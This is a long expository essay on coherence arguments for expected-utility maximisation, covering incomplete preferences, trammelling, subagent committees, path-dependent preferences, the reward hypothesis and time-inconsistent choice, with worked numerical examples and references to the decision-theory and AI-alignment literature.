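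Petersen argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that people who see trammelling in such cases confuse the choices an agent's preferences permit with the ones it makes. In his example, a mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach. But it had to go somewhere, so its choice doesn't show that it prefers that one to the other.

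The same distinction applies when an agent makes several choices. Suppose a woman has a gap between apples and oranges, even if one of them is large. She first chooses between an apple and a large orange, then between a large apple and an orange, and she keeps both of her choices. Her preferences rule out ending up with the ordinary apple and the ordinary orange, because she could have had the large versions of both. They permit the other three combinations:

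- the apple and the large apple
- the large orange and the large apple
- the large orange and the orange

If she ends up with two apples, she seems to prefer apples, and if she ends up with two oranges, she seems to prefer oranges. But no utility function that values each fruit separately would permit both results. To permit two apples, it would have to give the apple at least as much utility as the large orange, and to permit two oranges, it would have to give the orange at least as much utility as the large apple. These conditions contradict each other if a larger fruit is always better.

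Wentworth objected in the comments that this moves the trammelling to the beginning. The agent somehow picks a plan when it starts, then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He didn't think it mattered that nobody could have predicted which plan it would pick.

Petersen replied that picking a plan does not remove any option that the agent's preferences permitted when it chose, so it might pick something else if it faced the same choice again. Another reader suggested that the only reason Petersen's agent cannot gain from a deal between its members is that it already behaves as if they had made one. Petersen disagreed because his agent may still choose either of two unranked options every time, or switch between them.

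They are right about different questions. If the plan covers everything the agent will ever do, the agent will act like a utility maximiser from the moment it starts, and the plans it might have chosen no longer affect its behaviour. But predicting what it will do before it has picked a plan requires knowing about the gaps in its preferences. Anyone dealing with a thousand copies of the agent also needs to know about them, since some copies may pick apples and others oranges.

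Wentworth later restated his concern in terms of revealed preferences, those an observer could infer from an agent's behaviour. He asked whether a capable agent following Petersen's rule would still reveal a gap, for example by refusing to pay to switch between two options in either direction. Petersen thought his results were grounds for optimism, but he had not yet worked out how his rule would combine with the other requirements in Thornley's proposal.

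Thornley also acknowledged that agents may have no reason to resist losing their gaps. An agent that prefers tea to coffee will usually resist becoming one that prefers coffee, because it would then make choices it now considers worse. But an agent with a gap between tea and coffee finds either choice acceptable, so it has no such reason to resist acquiring a preference. Reopening the gap would be harder, because the agent would then have a preference to protect.

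### Offers that nobody expected

Petersen's argument about plans works only if the agent knew that it might face its later choices. For choices the agent did not foresee at all, he extends his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, so that the agent never picks an option it knows is worse than one it could have had earlier. He then proves how much trammelling this can cause in cases without chance events.

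Surprises that involve no new outcomes cause no trammelling (Proposition 7). Suppose a woman with a gap between the egg and the album chooses the album and expects no further choices. Then a dealer unexpectedly offers her the egg in exchange for the album. She could have chosen either at the start, so she is still free to choose either.

New outcomes can cause trammelling. Suppose her original choice was between the album and the egg plus $1, and she again took the album. The dealer then unexpectedly offers her the egg without the dollar. She has no preference between the egg and the album, but she has already turned down a better deal on the egg, so she must refuse, as if she preferred the album.

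By Proposition 8, an agent with transitive preferences remains free to choose any of the available options if there are gaps between all of them and she prefers nothing else to any of them. Proposition 9 applies if the options fall into separate classes, with no gaps inside a class and a gap between any two options from different classes. She is then guaranteed to remain free among at least as many options as there are classes, because she can always choose freely among the best options from each class.

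This guarantee can be quite weak. Suppose each option is an egg or an album plus a whole number of dollars from $0 to $9. There are 20 options and 100 gaps between an egg and an album. The guarantee covers only the gap between the egg with $9 and the album with $9. That may be the most important gap when both of those options are available, but often they won't both be available.

The condition about classes also excludes some ordinary gaps. In Thornley's original example, ten million dollars might make the woman prefer the egg to the album. She could then compare the egg plus the money with both the plain egg and the album, even though she cannot compare those two with each other, so the options do not fall into separate classes. The pizzas do not either, because John and David agree that cheese is worse than everything else. Proposition 9 therefore does not apply to the example that started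 the argument.

### How members come to give up their vetoes

*Crystal Healing*, a LessWrong post from June 2023, is about how expected-utility maximisers might form from systems with incomplete preferences. In its example, a fair coin decides whether a two-member committee starts with the egg or the album, and someone then offers to swap that item for the other one plus $1. One member prefers the egg and the other prefers the album, each by more than a dollar. If both members give up their vetoes, they have the same equal chance of ending up with the egg or the album as if they had kept them, but they also get an extra dollar.

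But each member does better by keeping his own veto, whatever the other does. If the egg-lover gives up his veto and the album-lover doesn't, the committee always ends up with the album. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

The post lists several circumstances in which the members might cooperate anyway. They may expect to face the same problem indefinitely, or have some way to make binding commitments. They may reason so similarly that each can expect the other to make the same choice. Or they may be able to inspect each other's source code and cooperate only if the other will too. So a committee whose members think alike should be more likely to complete its preferences, even if they want different things.

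A large committee may be able to complete its preferences through agreements in smaller groups. *Coalition preferences with independent prospects*, which builds on a 2008 result by Baucells and Shapley, shows that this works under a condition on how independent the members' tastes are. If the smaller groups include everyone, overlap in a connected chain, and each have complete preferences, then so does the whole group. Roughly, a pair with complete preferences has settled on an exchange rate between its two members' utilities, and because the groups overlap, these rates can be combined to compare any two members. The ten-member topping committee from an earlier section would need only nine agreements between pairs, although each pair would have to settle every choice it might face.

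Without such agreements, a group can respect its members' unanimous preferences and still have incomplete preferences itself. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the members and the group all have complete expected-utility preferences, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) generalises this to individuals and groups whose preferences may be incomplete. The group then has a set of weightings instead of a single one, and something else, such as a contract, has to narrow the set down.

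*Crystal Healing* suggests that once an agent's preferences are complete, the money pumps for the other axioms will push it towards maximising expected utility. But the post ends with a more complicated picture, in which missing out on gains pushes an agent to form new preferences, while at the same time each new preference might close a cycle that someone could exploit. An agent that can't check whether all its preferences fit together may therefore do better to leave some gaps in them. This picture seems more realistic than expecting agents to acquire the axioms in the order Gustafsson defends them.

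Some readers objected that an agent with incomplete preferences may have no members who could make a deal, since it may simply lack information or the time to work out an answer. In his later exchange with Petersen, under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth guessed that such an agent would commit to whatever the members would have agreed, but said he had never worked through the maths.

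Another reader imagined a man who is about to have children and doesn't mind which of several possible children he gets. He can take a pill that will keep him indifferent forever. If he takes it and someone later offers him half a cent to rewind time and have different children, he will accept. Without the pill, he would refuse, which from his current perspective looks like turning down free money. But he has a good reason not to take the pill, because he expects to love the children he actually has.

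## Path-dependent preferences and hidden state

The man in the last example expects to love whichever children he has. If he had had different children, he would have been just as unwilling to exchange them for the ones he has now. His preferences are path-dependent, like those of the woman with the inherited watch. As with the watches, a theorist can include the history in the description of each option and then ask whether the preferences over these longer descriptions are consistent. It is hard to decide how much history to include, because with enough of it any behaviour is consistent.

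### Three meanings of path independence

Three ideas are easy to confuse here:

- Path-independent preferences do not depend on how the agent came to face its present options.
- Decision-tree separability is the principle that the rational status of options at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it.
- Path-independent choice, in the economist Charles Plott's sense, means that dividing a menu into parts, choosing from each part and then choosing among the winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu.

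Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave several sets of axioms for the property that now bears his name. *Locally Complete Path Independent Choice Functions and Their Lattices* traces the idea to Kenneth Arrow, who used it in 1963 to defend his requirement that a society's choices fit a single ranking. If C(A) is the set of options that an agent would accept from menu A, the property is

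C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B))

A man who always orders the second-cheapest wine violates path independence. Offered bottles at £10, £20 and £30, he takes the £20 bottle. But suppose the waiter first offers him only the £10 and £20 bottles. He picks the £20 bottle, and when the waiter then offers him a choice between that and the £30 bottle, he takes the £30 bottle.

The candidate in the dean's office violates Plott's condition even though her preferences are path-independent. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whatever she has been offered before. If she compares A with B and then the winner with C, she ends up with C, but if she compares B with C first and then the winner with A, she ends up with A.

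Preferences can also be path-independent when choices violate separability. Under Thornley's policy, for example, the woman who gave up an egg for her album has the same preferences as the woman who inherited an album, but may not make the same swaps.

Money-pump arguments require path-independent preferences, and Gustafsson's also require separability, as an earlier section explains. These arguments do not require Plott's condition as a premise; it is closer to a conclusion, because any agent with complete and transitive preferences satisfies it.

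The reverse does not hold, because choices can satisfy Plott's condition without fitting any preference order, as Ryan (2014) notes in *Path independent choice and the ranking of opportunity sets*. Suppose the woman with the egg accepts any option that is not worse than another on the menu. Dividing the menu never changes what she finally accepts. But no ranking produces all her choices, because she accepts either the egg or the album, and either the album or the egg plus $1, but only the egg plus $1 when the choice is between the two eggs.

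In *Representation Theorems for Path-Independent Choice Rules*, Yokote, Hafalir and colleagues (2023) show that a utility function can still represent choices like hers. They prove that a choice rule is path-independent exactly when it maximises a utility function with a property called ordinal concavity. However, this function assigns numbers to sets of options, so it is not the ranking of single options that the coherence argument was supposed to establish.

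### Splitting states by their history

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth proposed a general fix for path-dependent preferences. Whenever an agent's later preferences depend on how it reached a state, we split that state in two, one for each way of reaching it. We repeat this until the preferences between the new states are path-independent.

In his example, he prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from DC, but Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia. If we ignore where he came from, he seems to prefer each city to the other. If we split both cities by where he came from, there are four states and only two preferences, New York over Boston when he comes from DC and Boston over New York when he comes from Philadelphia, so the apparent cycle disappears. Where he came from is a hidden state because it affects his choices but is missing from a description such as "in New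 York".

The same repair works for an agent that notices it is repeating a cycle of choices and stops. A reader suggested that cyclic preferences would be fairly harmless to an agent with a cycle detector. Wentworth replied that such an agent only appears to have cyclic preferences. The detector is part of the agent's state and changes as the agent goes through the cycle, so the agent never returns to exactly the same state.

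Splitting can produce a lot of states. Another reader described an eater who has no preference between pizza toppings until he gets one, and then prefers every topping he hasn't tried to the ones he has. To predict which swaps he will accept, we need to know his current topping and which of the others he has tried. With n toppings, there are n possibilities for the current one and 2ⁿ⁻¹ for the rest, so he needs

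n × 2ⁿ⁻¹

states. That is 12 for three toppings, 5,120 for ten and more than ten million for twenty.

Two eaters who have tried the same toppings and now have the same one will accept the same swaps, so we can treat their histories as one state. If the order in which they tried the toppings also mattered, we would need far more states, because an eater who never repeats a topping can work through some or all of ten toppings in 9,864,100 different sequences.

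Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, develops a general version of this shortcut for problems with a fixed number of steps. Haskell groups two histories together if they lead to the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them whatever plan it follows from there, and they remain equivalent after the same further step is added to both. Haskell proves that these groups form the smallest memory with which one can still evaluate the agent's plans one step at a time.

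Having 5,120 states is mostly a problem for someone who has to list them. The eater only has to remember his current topping and ten yes-or-no facts about what he has tried. Wentworth preferred to describe him as having fixed tastes and learning about the toppings as he goes, although an eater who learns should perhaps be able to infer something about the tenth topping after disliking the other nine.

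### Choices that never come up

After splitting the states, Wentworth compares them. A traveller who reached New York from DC cannot swap this for having reached it from Philadelphia, so Wentworth says the traveller cannot have a preference between these two states. He treats this as a preferential gap and concludes that a unanimous committee can represent path-dependent preferences in the same way as incomplete ones.

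Representing the preferences over the four states in his example would take a committee of two. One member ranks both states reached from DC above both states reached from Philadelphia, and the other ranks the Philadelphia states higher. They agree that the traveller from DC should prefer New York and that the traveller from Philadelphia should prefer Boston. They disagree only about which starting city is better, and the traveller isn't choosing between starting cities.

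If we only want to represent choices that can arise, a single utility function is enough. It can assign 1 to New York from DC and to Boston from Philadelphia, and 0 to the other two states. The reader who described the eater asked whether a committee could represent him without an unreasonably large number of members. One member is enough, with a utility equal to the number of toppings the eater has tried so far. Every swap he wants raises this number by one, and every other swap leaves it the same.

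This is very different from the gap between the egg and the album, because a dealer can offer the woman that choice, and adding a dollar to one option doesn't make her prefer it. A missing preference between two hidden states may mean only that the agent never faces the choice. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls preferences non-practical if they include a comparison between prospects that no possible choice could offer. Path dependence is therefore weaker evidence for a committee than Wentworth suggests.

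Sometimes, though, an earlier choice determines which hidden state the agent will be in. If the traveller is still at home and can take a train to New York through either city, he has to compare the two ways of arriving. He may then have a preference, be indifferent, or have a real gap in his preferences.

Haskell assumes that the agent can make all such comparisons, for example between the same plan after a traumatic history and after an elating one. The agent's separate preferences after each history aren't enough, because without further structure nothing connects them. So Haskell's method for finding the smallest memory requires the comparisons that Wentworth says the traveller doesn't have.

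In the comments, Wentworth clarified that "internal" state can be observable. For example, a market's distribution of wealth is internal because the market cannot choose it, but outsiders can observe much of it.

### A market with two traders

Markets were Wentworth's main example of a system that is hard to exploit but has no utility function. Suppose a market consists of two traders whose combined wealth is 100. At any price, one spends 80% of her wealth on a certain good, and the other spends 20% of his.

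| Her wealth | His wealth | She spends | He spends | The market spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| 30 | 70 | 24 | 14 | 38 |

They might have started with 50 each and bet 20 on a football match. After the match, prices and total wealth are the same whoever won, but the market spends either 62 or 38 on the good, depending on who won. A single consumer with 100 to spend would have no reason to change what she buys after a bet that left her wealth unchanged.

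In 1953, the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when the distribution of wealth makes no difference to total demand. At any given prices, everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way, whoever they are and however rich they are. Formally, the highest utility that consumer i can reach with wealth w at prices p must be expressible as

vᵢ(p, w) = aᵢ(p) + b(p)·w

where b(p) is the same function for everyone. Consumers may still differ in aᵢ(p), so their tastes need not be identical. The two traders fail the condition because she would spend 80 cents of an extra dollar on the good and he would spend 20. Real consumers presumably fail it too, since a pensioner and a student are unlikely to spend an extra dollar in the same way.

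A market that fails Gorman's condition can still act like a single consumer. If the two traders' shares of wealth stay at 70% and 30%, the market always spends 62% of its wealth on the good, just as one consumer with intermediate tastes would. The market also acts like a single consumer under any other fixed split, and traders might fix the split by contract. But no single consumer can represent the two traders at every distribution of wealth.

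In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed more generally that, with enough different consumers, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way, even if every consumer maximises utility. This supports the claim that markets need not act like a single consumer.

The step from there to Wentworth's claim about path dependence is less well documented. One reader searched the economics literature with a colleague and reported finding no sufficiently general proof that a market lacks a utility function. He thought Wentworth's version was an original result, easy to argue for informally, that nobody had written down properly. The two-trader example shows that such markets are possible, but how general the result is remains an open question.

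Wentworth's other claim, that markets cannot be exploited, depends on the traders doing business with each other. Suppose one trader would give three oranges for an apple and the other would give three apples for an orange. An outsider can make both trades and end up two apples and two oranges ahead. Each trader is happy with their own exchange, but together they have lost two of each fruit.

This can't happen if the traders have already made every exchange that would benefit them both. If an outsider could still take some of each fruit without making either trader worse off, the traders could have divided that fruit between themselves and both gained, so they would have had an exchange left to make.

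An efficient market's response to an outside offer may not be fully determined. Wentworth imagined offering a market $5,000 for five Apple shares. Any of the shareholders could supply them, and the traders could divide the money in many ways. Each division distributes wealth differently, so two markets that made the same visible trade may respond differently to the next offer.

### Can any behaviour count as consistent?

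Splitting states can be taken too far. The candidate in the dean's office paid $60 and ended up with the contract she had started with. But if her history is part of the outcome, "contract A after going round once" is different from "contract A at the start", so she has not returned to where she began and her preferences contain no cycle.

The same trick works for any agent that always takes some definite action. We give a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent does what it would actually do, and 0 to every other history. The agent then maximises utility, whatever it does. Rohin Shah made this point in 2018 with the example of a robot that only twitches. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that coherence therefore rules out no behaviour if an agent can have preferences about whole histories.

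The trick sometimes works without a history. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, consider an agent whose action depends only on its current state. It maximises its total reward if it gets +1 for taking that action and −1 for taking any other.

A reader of *Why Subagents?* worried that utility functions would not be a useful idea if everything could have one. Wentworth answered with an analogy from physics. In a static electric field, moving an electron from one point to another takes the same energy by every route, but most conceivable force fields lack this property. He argued that most conceivable patterns of preference likewise contain cycles, so it is informative to learn that an agent's preferences don't.

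This answer works as long as we have settled in advance what the states are. If an electron's position included the route it had taken, the electron would never return to the same position, and every field would pass the test.

### Which differences between outcomes count?

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson answers with the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, under which we should treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. This is why he would not let the candidate escape the money pump by objecting to the missed opportunity.

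He tests the principle on a man who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But the man prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. His preferences look cyclic, but he may reasonably care about whether he is a coward, so staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

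Suppose he also prefers mountaineering to staying at home when his only alternative was Rome. This would complete a cycle, but no money pump seems possible, because if someone offers him mountaineering, Rome is no longer his only alternative. Gustafsson replies that the man may care about the cowardice, not the list of alternatives. The outcome would then be "staying at home without being a coward", and someone could offer him a choice between that and mountaineering.

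The coffee drinker from an earlier section, who can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not of one, also poses a problem for the principle. If rationality requires her to be indifferent whenever she can't taste a difference, then under the principle one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, although one and three taste different. Gustafsson answers that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, because only the one-lump cup tastes different from a three-lump cup.

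In the other examples, the principle sensibly allows the traveller to care about which cities he has just seen and the eater to care about novelty. But these judgements depend on a view about what it is reasonable to care about, which the axioms of expected utility do not supply. If, as Hume thought, no desire is more rational than another, then rationality never requires indifference between two outcomes. The principle then merges no outcomes, so the axioms rule out no preferences. John Broome similarly concluded that the axioms are empty without some rational limits on what people may prefer.

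The principle is even harder to apply to a market or a bacterium, since it's unclear what rationality could require of either. For a selection theorem, it may be better to ask which differences affect survival. A trader's chances of going bankrupt depend on her cash, her goods and how she will trade in future, not on whether she enjoys paying for contracts. Two histories that leave all three the same can count as one outcome. By this standard, the candidate has lost $60, and the two distributions of wealth in the market are different states because they lead to different trades. This also supplies something like the resource that Shah said coherence arguments need.

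### When can a reward ignore the past?

Reinforcement learning provides a precise version of the problem. A learning system receives a numerical reward at each step and learns to maximise the total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is roughly that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of such a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what preferences an agent must have for this to be true.

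Their agent has preferences over lotteries whose prizes are finite histories of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, there is a utility function u over histories. One can then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility gained over the whole history, but calculating them may require remembering everything that has happened.

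For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. They state it in terms of lotteries, but it is easier to understand in terms of utility. Let t·A be the history in which step t happens first and then A follows. For every step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, such that for all A and B

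u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)]

Adding the same step before two futures may shrink the difference between them, but can't reverse it or create a difference where there was none.

The rest of the derivation is short. We set the utility of the empty history to 0, write r(t) for the utility of step t alone, and let B be the empty history. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A)

Applying this repeatedly gives the discounted sum that reinforcement learning uses, r(t₁) + γ(t₁)·r(t₂) + γ(t₁)·γ(t₂)·r(t₃) and so on. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

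The eater violates the fifth axiom. He is indifferent between a single pepperoni pizza and a single mushroom pizza, so the right-hand side of the equation is zero. But after a mushroom pizza he would rather have pepperoni next than mushroom again, so the left-hand side isn't zero, and no value of γ makes the two sides equal. If each observation included whether the topping was new, he would satisfy the axiom, with a reward of 1 for each new topping and 0 for each repeated one. This is the same as Wentworth's repair, because it adds the relevant part of the history to the observation.

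Bowling and colleagues also allow the reward to come from a designer who observes more than the agent does. Someone still has to remember the past toppings, but the designer could do this instead of the agent and send the agent a reward of 1 or 0.

Later work has looked at which parts of this result depend on how the problem is set up. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language, whose meaning is the preferences they express. They point out that Bowling and colleagues chose one of several ways to connect preferences over histories with preferences over policies, the rules by which an agent acts. Bowling and colleagues define one policy as better than another if, from some point onwards, the histories it produces are always better. Abel and Ho also mention a 2025 paper by Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues on agents that carry a "stock",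 which allows goals such as keeping a total within a range.

Splitting states does not help when the agent's preferences have gaps, because completeness is one of the five axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude goals with incomparable outcomes. If an agent cannot compare the egg with the album, a single reward cannot represent its preferences, however much the agent remembers.

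### Combining work and play

Path dependence can also arise in an agent with complete preferences, when it combines several goals that each ignore the past. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) gives the example of someone who has to choose between work and play every day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but play loses half its value for each day of delay, while work loses only a tenth. The value of a plan is the sum of its value for work and its value for play:

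| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the same table will apply, and the best plan will again be to play for one more day. If she follows the best plan each day, she will play forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

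From today's perspective, playing tomorrow as well would gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in play and lose 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 in work, so it isn't worth it. When tomorrow comes, the same day of play gains 0.5 and loses only 0.3.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. The proof treats the goals like the members of a group in Harsanyi's theorem, from the previous section, so the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate goals' values. It also assumes dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent's preferences today about what to do tomorrow match the preferences it will have tomorrow.

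Suppose two plans begin with the same action, and from tomorrow's point of view they differ by D₁ for one goal and D₂ for the other. With weights w₁ and w₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, today's difference between the plans is

w₁·γ₁·D₁ + w₂·γ₂·D₂

Tomorrow's difference will be w₁·D₁ + w₂·D₂. For today's preferences always to match tomorrow's, today's difference must be a fixed multiple of tomorrow's, whatever D₁ and D₂ are. This is possible only if γ₁ equals γ₂, so no fixed weights will work if the goals have different discount factors.

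The solution is to multiply each goal's weight by its own discount factor after each step. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9, so another day of play gains 0.25 and loses 0.27. This is how it seemed the day before, so she now keeps to her plan. The agent needs to store only one extra number for each goal, which is much less than a full history.

Pitis describes this as keeping track of past play. But in the example, the weights shrink in the same way whether she works or plays, so she only needs to know how many days have passed since she made the plan. Her past actions would affect the weights only if the discount factors depended on what she did.

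She therefore has a complete ranking of plans every day, and none of her individual goals depends on the past, but her combined preferences still depend on when she started. Pitis points out the awkward consequence that her preferences on the first day control everything she does afterwards.

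## Preferences that change over time

The woman who combined work and play could keep to her plan only by letting her first day's preferences control all her later days. Otherwise her preferences about each day would change when that day came, which coherence arguments assume never happens.

### What counts as a change

Suppose a woman who has drunk coffee every morning for years starts drinking tea. There are several possible explanations:

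- New information: she has read that coffee is bad for her blood pressure. She cares about her health as much as before, but her beliefs have changed.
- Changed instrumental value: she drank coffee to stay awake on night shifts, and she now works during the day.
- A fixed preference that mentions dates: she has always wanted coffee in winter and tea in summer, and it is June.
- A real change in what she wants: she knows nothing new and coffee does for her what it always did, but she now prefers tea.

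Only a real change in preferences violates the assumption that preferences are static. To detect one, we can describe two options completely, including their dates, and ask an agent to choose between them at two different times with the same information. If she chooses tea one morning in June, and would have chosen tea for that morning when asked in January, her preferences haven't changed.

The economist Robert Strotz (1955) made the same distinction in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, using champagne as an example. He might care especially about drinking champagne next 26 September because it is his birthday, or because it is a certain number of days away. If only the birthday matters, he will care just as much when the day is closer.

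The distinction isn't always this clear. If coffee stops giving the woman pleasure, we could say that she always wanted pleasure and that coffee has become a worse way to get it. With enough ingenuity, we can explain away almost any change of taste like this, just as we can explain away almost any cycle by adding history to the outcomes.

An agent's preferences can change because of outside events or because of its own choices. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin say that a person's well-being depends partly on her past behaviour, temporary fluctuations in her tastes and changes in her environment, so she has to predict their effects when she plans ahead. For example, someone who shops while hungry has to predict what she will want once she is no longer hungry.

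*Changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice* (Hammond 1976) gives the classic example of a preference change caused by one's own choices, that of a potential addict. She would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop. Her second choice is never to take it, and her last is to become addicted. But once she has started, she will prefer carrying on to stopping. If she is naive, she starts, intending to stop, and becomes addicted, whereas if she is sophisticated, she foresees this and never starts.

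Splitting states by their history doesn't help here, although it removed the traveller's apparent cycle in the previous section. Before and after she starts taking the drug, the potential addict compares the same two complete histories, "start and stop" and "start and carry on", but ranks them in opposite orders. Unlike someone whose tastes change with age, she can avoid the change in her preferences by never taking the drug.

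### A reversal in numbers

Suppose a woman values money at its full amount if she gets it today and at half that amount if she gets it on any later day. She can choose a voucher that pays $100 on day 10 or one that pays $150 on day 11.

| | $100 on day 10 | $150 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her on day 0 | 50 | 75 |
| Value to her on day 10 | 100 | 75 |

On day 0 she prefers the larger voucher, and on day 10 the smaller one. She follows the same rule throughout, but because the vouchers have dates on them, her preference between them changes.

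If she has no foresight, a dealer can make money from this. She starts with the $100 voucher and pays him $1 on day 0 to exchange it for the $150 voucher. On day 10 she pays him another $1 to change back. She now has the voucher she started with and is $2 poorer. He could have charged almost $25 each time, because on the day of each swap she values the new voucher $25 more than the one she gives up.

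A sophisticated agent avoids this because she foresees that she would change back on day 10, so the first swap would only cost her money. She refuses it and collects her $100. She loses nothing, although on day 0 she would have liked to wait for the $150.

However, the dealer can exploit her foresight if she starts with the $150 voucher. He tells her that on day 10 he will offer her the $100 voucher in exchange for hers plus a $1 fee, unless she pays him $20 now. She knows she would accept the later offer and end up with $99 on day 10, which is worth only 49.5 to her on day 0. Paying him to stay away gives her 75 − 20 = 55, so she pays. She could have kept the $150 voucher for free by refusing both offers, as a resolute agent would.

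Strotz worked out which kinds of discounting avoid such reversals. In his model, someone on day τ values a plan by adding up the utility u of what she consumes on each day t, multiplied by a weight λ that depends on how far away the day is:

V(τ) = Σ λ(t − τ)·u(cₜ, t)

An agent keeps to her plans only if the relative weights she gives any two future days stay the same as those days approach. This happens only if each extra day of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor k, so that the weight on a day d days away is λ(d) = kᵈ.

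Impatience alone therefore doesn't cause a reversal. If the woman halved the value of money for every day of delay, the $100 and $150 vouchers would be worth about 0.098 and 0.073 to her on day 0, and 100 and 75 on day 10. She would be extremely impatient, but would prefer the $100 voucher on both days. With a factor of 0.9 per day, she would prefer the $150 voucher on both days. In the original example, her preference reverses because she discounts the delay from today to tomorrow, but not the delay from day 10 to day 11 when both are in the future.

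Even then, she changes her mind only if the later payment is between $100 and $200, because she would never wait for less and would always wait for more. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* studies cases in which the naive and sophisticated plans coincide, so the agent never revises its plan. Such agents are less vulnerable to exploitation even though their tastes change.

The woman's rule can come from a reasonable concern for her future, even though it may look like a mistake. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a forward-looking person should care about her overall well-being on future days, not just her immediate pleasure. They conclude that such a person is necessarily time inconsistent.

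A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a person's well-being W on any day is that day's pleasure u, plus half of the next day's well-being, plus a quarter of the well-being of the day after that. If there are three days, then

W₂ = u₂

W₁ = u₁ + ½W₂ = u₁ + ½u₂

W₀ = u₀ + ½W₁ + ¼W₂ = u₀ + ½u₁ + ½u₂

On day 0, she gives days 1 and 2 equal weight, but on day 1 she gives day 2 only half as much weight as day 1. The weights change because, on day 0, the pleasure of day 2 counts both directly and through her well-being on day 1. If there are more days and the weights on well-being keep halving, every later day's pleasure has a weight of ½, which is the rule the woman with the vouchers follows.

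Time consistency can also conflict with other properties one might want in a theory of choice. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) report in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* that standard models cannot, in general, be time consistent while both describing an agent's patience separately from its attitude to risk and allowing the agent not to care when it learns a gamble's result.

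### Is it irrational to change?

The argument against changing preferences goes roughly as follows:

1. If an agent's preferences change, some series of offers will leave it paying for something it could have kept for free.
2. This is a loss by the agent's own standards.
3. Preferences that lead to such a loss are irrational.
4. A capable agent will get rid of irrational preferences, so changing preferences are unstable.

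Step 1 is true of the vouchers only because the change is predictable. Someone whose tastes change without warning may pay to reverse an earlier purchase, but that isn't a money pump, because she couldn't have planned for the change.

Some preference changes also give a dealer no trade to exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a patient wakes up in hospital with amnesia. Either she had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or she will have a painful nine-hour one tomorrow. Most people would hope for the ten-hour operation, because it would be over. A week earlier, they would presumably have chosen the shorter one, but no trade can now change what happened yesterday. Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argue that this bias towards the future can still do harm. Someone who always wants a massage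 to look forward to might keep choosing short ones later over long ones sooner, and get much less massage over his life.

Step 2 raises the question of whose standards count. The man who preferred a flat above a nightclub at twenty preferred a house in a village at forty. Suppose he owned the house at twenty, paid to swap it for the flat, and paid again at forty to swap back. He would end up with the house and less money, but he would also have spent twenty years living where he wanted to live. The money was well spent by his standards at twenty and may have been wasted by his standards at forty, so there is no neutral sense in which he has lost.

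This reply doesn't work for the vouchers, because nobody gets any pleasure from owning one voucher rather than the other between day 0 and day 10. The woman's preferences differ between the two days, but on both days she would rather have kept her original voucher without paying the fees.

That still leaves step 3. When she had no foresight, her mistake was to believe on day 0 that she would keep the larger voucher. When she paid the dealer $20 to stay away, she had no false beliefs and chose the best result she could get, but her preferences on day 10 would have stopped her from getting a better one. She is like the two traders in the previous section, who each made a good exchange but together gave away two apples and two oranges.

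The step therefore assumes that rationality requires a person to cooperate with herself over time. This seems plausible for someone who cares about her retirement all her life but spends each month's savings on a treat. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, inconsistent choices may be inevitable for someone who changes so much that none of her concerns last. Whether anyone was irrational matters less for selection, because all the fees come out of the same bank account.

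### Choosing between one's selves

Strotz described sophisticated choice and advance commitment as two strategies for someone who knows that her preferences will change. He committed himself by having his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. He thought people don't commit themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will even pay to keep their options open.

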